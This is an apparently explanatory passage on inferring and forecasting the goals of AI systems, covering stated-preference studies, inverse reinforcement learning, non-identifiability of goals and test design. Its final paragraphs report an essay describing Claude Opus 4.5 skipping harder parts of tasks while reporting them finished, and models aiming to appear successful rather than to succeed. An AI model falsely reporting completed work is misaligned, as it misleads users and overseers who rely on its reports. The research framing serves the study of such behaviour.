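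The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because Chawla's test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time each, the test requires it to choose A over C at least as often. A model that chooses A over C only 70 per cent of the time fails the test without creating a cycle. Many pairs in Mazeika's list also differ greatly in value, which makes consistency easier. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the position of the options on the screen never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one option was better in every way, but it decided 42 per cent of comparisons between equally valuable options.

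### Consistent choices and inconsistent errors

A model's preferences can become more orderly while its errors become more scattered. Mazeika and colleagues recorded models' stated preferences between outcomes, while *The Hot Mess of AI* recorded how models fail at tasks with a right answer. Suppose the cleaning robot chooses clean floors over a full bag every time someone asks, and gets each of 100 steps in a cleaning job right 99 per cent of the time. It will finish only 37 per cent of its jobs without a mistake, and the mistakes will come in different rooms. Its preference is still perfectly consistent, and so is its goal if that preference guides its cleaning.

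In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences guide work in this way. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and could predict 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if their work was the best. Judges who did not know which outcome the work was for preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

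The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try hard. Models also did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful, so consequences could affect their effort even though their detailed ranking of outcomes did not. It is therefore risky to treat a model's stated preferences as its behavioural objective, however consistent they are. Preferences may still influence decisions more than they influence effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did a task.

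## Inferring and forecasting the goals of a limited system

If a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to how it works, an observer can look at what it does instead. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring a reward from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a reward the developer has supplied, while the inverse methods start with a record of the policy and look for a reward that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field began with the aims of modelling how people and animals learn and giving machines a reward they could use to behave as skilfully as an expert. Both aims require an assumption about how the agent gets from a reward to its actions, and limits on computation affect that step.

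### From behaviour to reward

The simplest methods assume that the agent always takes the best action available. A reward R then explains the behaviour if, in every situation s, the chosen action π(s) is worth at least as much as any other action a:

$$Q_R(s,\pi(s))\ \ge\ Q_R(s,a)$$

Here Q_R(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes all actions equally good, and so do many more interesting rewards. Since real agents also make mistakes, later methods usually assume some noise:

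$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}$$

The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. This formula is the same as the one for a compressed policy, but with the pull towards a default action removed. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the usual assumptions, and how far an agent can depart from them before the inference goes wrong.

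The ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to copy the agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that an imitator can match an expert without identifying the expert's reward, by reproducing how often the relevant features occur, such as lane changes or near misses. The ambiguity becomes a problem when conditions change. Watching the agent in more environments, such as the heating controller on a hot day, usually reduces the ambiguity, but only if the observer knows how the agent plans.

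### A near prize and a far one

Suppose an agent in a maze takes a small prize nearby instead of a large one further away. Before seeing this, an observer thought the agent was equally likely to value either prize more, and equally likely to plan 2 steps ahead or 5. The agent can see the far prize only if it plans 5 steps ahead.

| Values more | Steps planned | Prize it takes | Probability before | Probability after |
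|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near prize | 2 | Near | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Near prize | 5 | Near | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Far prize | 2 | Near | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Far prize | 5 | Far | 1/4 | 0 |

Three of the four combinations lead to the near prize, and the agent values the far prize more in only one of those three. So when the observer sees the agent take the near prize, the probability that it values the far prize more falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the observer knows that the agent plans 2 steps ahead, the probability stays at 1/2, because such an agent takes the near prize whatever it values. If the observer knows that it plans 5 steps ahead, the probability falls to 0.

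An observer who knows how far ahead an agent plans can avoid a wrong inference about its goal, but may still be unable to identify the goal from its behaviour. An observer who learns that the agent plans only 2 steps ahead ends up less sure of its goal than one who knows nothing about its planning. Watching the agent in the same maze for longer would not help, because all three agents that remain possible take the near prize every time. The observer could instead move both prizes to within 2 steps of the agent, so that its choice shows which one it values more. If it now takes the large prize, the observer also learns that it plans only 2 steps ahead, since otherwise it would have taken that prize the first time.

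### Why simplicity does not separate a goal from a way of planning

The calculation worked because it allowed only two ways of planning, both of which aim at what the agent values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without such a restriction. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). For any reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

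One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not be, because several absurd explanations are at least about as simple as the true one:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does whatever π does | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 |
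| Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans as p does | −R |

Their proof compares description lengths, written K. A program for the true pair (p, R) becomes a program for π with one more short instruction, to apply p to R. A program for π becomes a program for any of the first three pairs in the table with a few extra lines. If neither addition is longer than c, then

$$K(\text{absurd pair})\ \le\ K(\pi)+c\ \le\ K(p,R)+2c$$

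No explanation of the behaviour can be much simpler than these three. The last pair in the table has only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the true pair. We therefore cannot distinguish an agent that wants the far prize from one that hates it and always plans for the outcome it likes least just by preferring simpler explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, supported mainly by how much people disagree about what is rational. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true pair a very short description.

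Taking running time into account does not help either. A planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself, and a small change makes the greedy planners nearly as fast. So even if a penalty on computation affects which goal a system learns, an observer cannot use that penalty to infer which goal explains the finished system.

The theorem assumes the observer knows what the agent does in every situation, so the observer can predict its actions without knowing its goal. The goal matters for prediction when the agent's planning changes. After a developer upgrades the agent in the maze from planning 2 steps ahead to planning 5, it will start fetching the far prize if it values that prize more, and otherwise carry on as before. A developer who relaxes a limit on computation needs to know which goal the agent has, but its old behaviour may be equally consistent with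 both.

To infer an agent's goals, an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and suggest that people often agree about one another's motives because they share them. Looking inside the agent may also help. In one of their examples, Alice holds strong cards in a poker game, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to match his bet. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. She makes the same decision either way, but follows a different procedure to reach it. An observer who could read that procedure and understood what each part of it represented could tell which goal she had.

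Developers know some of a learned system's limits because they set them, which gives them an advantage over psychologists studying people. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot run a planner that needs more steps than those layers allow. But developers still have to find out how the network uses the steps it has.

### Inferring the limit along with the goal

An observer who overlooks a limit may mistake it for a preference. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tended not to notice ice on the road. They fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to the driver's routes, allowing for a reward for driving on ice. Even at the best fit, the fitted driver moved more erratically than the original, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly avoided one of two icy patches that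 the original had crossed about equally often.

The poor fit at least indicated that something was wrong, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that an observer may get no such sign. The paper studies agents that discount future rewards at different rates, so that some plan mainly for the near future. Under one common method, if the observer assumes the wrong rate, either no reward reproduces the behaviour or essentially only one does. That one may be wrong, and the observer would have neither a poor fit nor a competing reward to reveal the error.

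Yao and colleagues suggest comparing several agents that share a goal but plan over different horizons. In their experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount rates could explain all the agents' behaviour, and this was usually enough to identify both the rates and the reward. A developer might do something similar by running one language model with several reasoning budgets, as long as the budget does not change the model's goal.

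An observer can infer an agent's goal even when its plan fails. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches a limited number of possible situations, carries out the best partial plan it finds, and then plans again. The paper's program simulates many such agents with different goals and gives more weight to those whose moves match the observed ones. In one puzzle, an agent uses its key on the first of two doors between it and a blue gem, without realizing that it should have collected two other keys first. The program still infers that the agent's goal is the blue gem.

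After three quarters of the agent's moves, the program ranked the right goal first in 74 per cent of the gem puzzles, which had three possible goals, and in 87 per cent of the computer-security problems, which had 20. Standard inverse reinforcement learning did no better than chance on either, because it could not finish its calculations in such large environments. When the researchers gave it the agents' paths in advance, which no real observer would have, it reached 80 per cent on the gem puzzles and 100 per cent on the security problems. The program's main advantage was therefore that it needed far less computation to reach a useful answer. Its guesses also matched human judgements more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 across ten paths judged by eight people, compared with 0.51 for the standard method.

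Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the typical search limit by hand. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer it from the behaviour. They average over possible budgets β:

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_\beta P(\beta)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,\beta)$$

and look for the reward R and the distribution of budgets that best predict the agent's actions. This would be slow if each budget needed its own simulation. They avoid that by using planning methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer, so that one long run also provides the answers for every shorter one.

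Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a model that treats every mistake as noise. The method recovered the planning budgets almost perfectly, and they suggest that its remaining errors came from misjudging how much the agents valued each exit. In this test, the planning budget was easier to infer than the goal, although the agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

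The gains were much smaller with human data. In chess, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves when players were grouped by rating, and the best alternative predicted 43.8 per cent. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, the method was 0.1 percentage points better than the noise model when players were grouped by skill and 0.8 points worse when games were grouped by difficulty. The inferred budgets made sense, since they rose with a chess player's rating and with the time allowed. But the researchers assumed that chess players want to win, so the chess results are about inferring limits rather than goals.

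A limit can even make a goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares a driver who plans well ahead with a short-sighted one as each approaches slower traffic. The driver who plans ahead merges in the same way whether or not they like to drive fast. The short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like speed, but merges and stays in lane if they prefer to go slowly, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference. Chan and colleagues also tested several kinds of irrationality in 20 small simulated environments. All but one made the reward easier to infer at some strength, if the observer modelled the irrationality correctly.

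When the observer wrongly treated a systematic bias as random noise, the inference was sometimes worse than making no inference. An observer given the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one using the noise model. Chan and colleagues simulated all of these agents because they would have had no independent way to check a real person's reward.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a practical way around that problem. Researchers observe agents on tasks where the reward is already known, learn how rewards lead to behaviour, and apply the result to other tasks. With a learned system, researchers know which reward it was trained on, but the system may have learned a proxy for that reward. The method would therefore need known-reward tasks without plausible proxies, or agents whose goals the researchers had set by hand, like the birds in the foraging experiments.

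### A procedure for forecasting

So far, the observer has started with a finished agent. A designer wants to know earlier what goal training is likely to produce. The research on learned goals suggests a procedure:

1. List the goals that would earn a high score in training.
2. Estimate how much training score each goal would lose, and how costly it would be for the network to represent and pursue.
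3. Look for near-ties, where small differences or chance could decide the outcome.
4. Train several systems with different random seeds.
5. Test them in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure in small systems, with mixed results. They can list the candidate goals most easily when they designed the environment, but they can still miss some. Few people would have guessed that a maze-running agent's preferences depended on which colour channel it used. A missing candidate distorts the later steps, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list. Suppose the cleaning robot's maker lists only clean floors and a full bag as possible goals, but the robot's learned goal is to make itself heavier. When it vacuums up the soil from the potted plant, the maker will conclude with near certainty that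 its goal is a full bag.

Researchers have estimated losses and costs most successfully when they could measure the same systems or similar ones, as with the loss-complexity formula and Brown and Young's model of preferences between objects. A designer with a new kind of system would have to collect such measurements first.

Near-ties in the computation two goals require are harder to spot, because they can depend on details that many designers would not think to check, such as how many layers of the input show the dish in the cheese game. If two goals seem to require similar amounts of computation, it is safer to forecast a probability for each than to name the one that requires less.

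Training several systems shows whether chance matters, but a few runs prove little. If n runs all learn the same goal, the largest share p of runs that could plausibly learn another is roughly the solution to

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For 5 runs, p is 45 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent for 20 runs, and getting it down to 5 per cent takes 59. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train hundreds of agents because their mazes were small.

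The last step has the most support. A good test is one whose result the observer expects to learn a lot from, which has a standard measure:

$$\text{expected information gain}=H(\text{goal})-\mathbb E\big[H(\text{goal}\mid\text{result})\big]$$

H measures uncertainty in bits. After the agent in the maze takes the near prize, the observer's uncertainty about its goal is 0.92 bits. Watching the agent repeat the same maze would remove none of this uncertainty, but watching it choose with both prizes within 2 steps would remove all of it.

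In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) used this measure to choose tests of planning ability. They simulated agents that looked 1, 2 or 3 steps ahead in branching puzzles with hidden rewards. From five attempts at a puzzle with two levels, the best possible observer identified the planning depth 33 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. With six levels, the figure was 72 per cent. The observer already knew the agents' goal, but the same calculation applies when the observer is trying to infer the goal.

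For the cleaning robot, one test can separate three of the candidates better than another:

| Goal | Near a potted plant | Offered light packing beads and heavy coins |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floors | Leaves the soil in the pot | Picks up both |
| Full bag | Vacuums up the soil | Goes for the beads |
| Heavier robot | Vacuums up the soil | Goes for the coins |

The plant test can't distinguish the goal of having a full bag from the goal of being heavier, but the test with beads and coins can distinguish all three goals. Both tests assume that the robot can carry out each plan and isn't hiding its goal.

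Even if the designer identifies the goal, the system's actions in new conditions may depend on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. It has correctly learned how often each treatment works and how often patients have good blood pressure. Then all its patients start taking a drug that keeps their blood pressure at the good level. One model of the disease that fits all the earlier data predicts that A will help 20 per cent of these patients and B will help 80 per cent. Another that fits equally well predicts 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. An observer who knows the AI's goal and knows it chooses optimally still cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

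Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out at least one action in such cases, and when only one action remains. The observer can rule out an action more often if the new condition was already common in training. This uncertainty would remain even without computational limits.

### Where the procedure breaks down

The procedure fails at its first step with large language models, because no one can list all their possible goals. Anything a person can describe could be a goal, and a model trained on much of the internet may represent most of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their finite list of goals an important limitation even when inferring people's goals. Without a list, researchers can't compare goals or tell whether two are nearly tied. Repeating the full training of a large model dozens of times is also far too expensive, although developers could repeat its later, cheaper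 stages.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that inverse reinforcement learning could help reconstruct the objectives of models trained on human feedback. This method might well find a reward that fits, but there may be no single goal for that reward to describe. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attributes much of the models' behaviour to a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training". On this account, models often try to appear successful, but this comes mostly from many separate habits and drives.

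The essay relies mainly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very difficult tasks with little supervision, so it may not describe ordinary use or newer models. Its examples show how hard it is to distinguish a goal from a limit. Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts of a large task and reported that it had finished. It tended to do this just before it ran out of room for more text, so it may have been trying to fit within the limit. Opus 4.6 had five times as much room but tended to stop after using around half to two thirds of it, which trying to fit within the limit explains less well. A habit of stopping early, learned because training penalized long answers, could explain both.

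The essay also reports that Opus 4.5, when asked, would usually admit right away that it had not finished. This counts against the idea that it had simply lost track of the task. The procedure recommends this kind of test because a model that had forgotten part of its instructions would probably answer differently from one that had skipped it.

An observer can therefore still compare particular candidate goals, such as doing a task well and appearing to have done it well. These goals lead to different behaviour on work that is hard to check, where the author expects problems to last longest. The author gives a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour described in the essay will be much rarer within a year on similar work, but thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. The author could forecast where a model will misbehave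 without knowing all of its motives.
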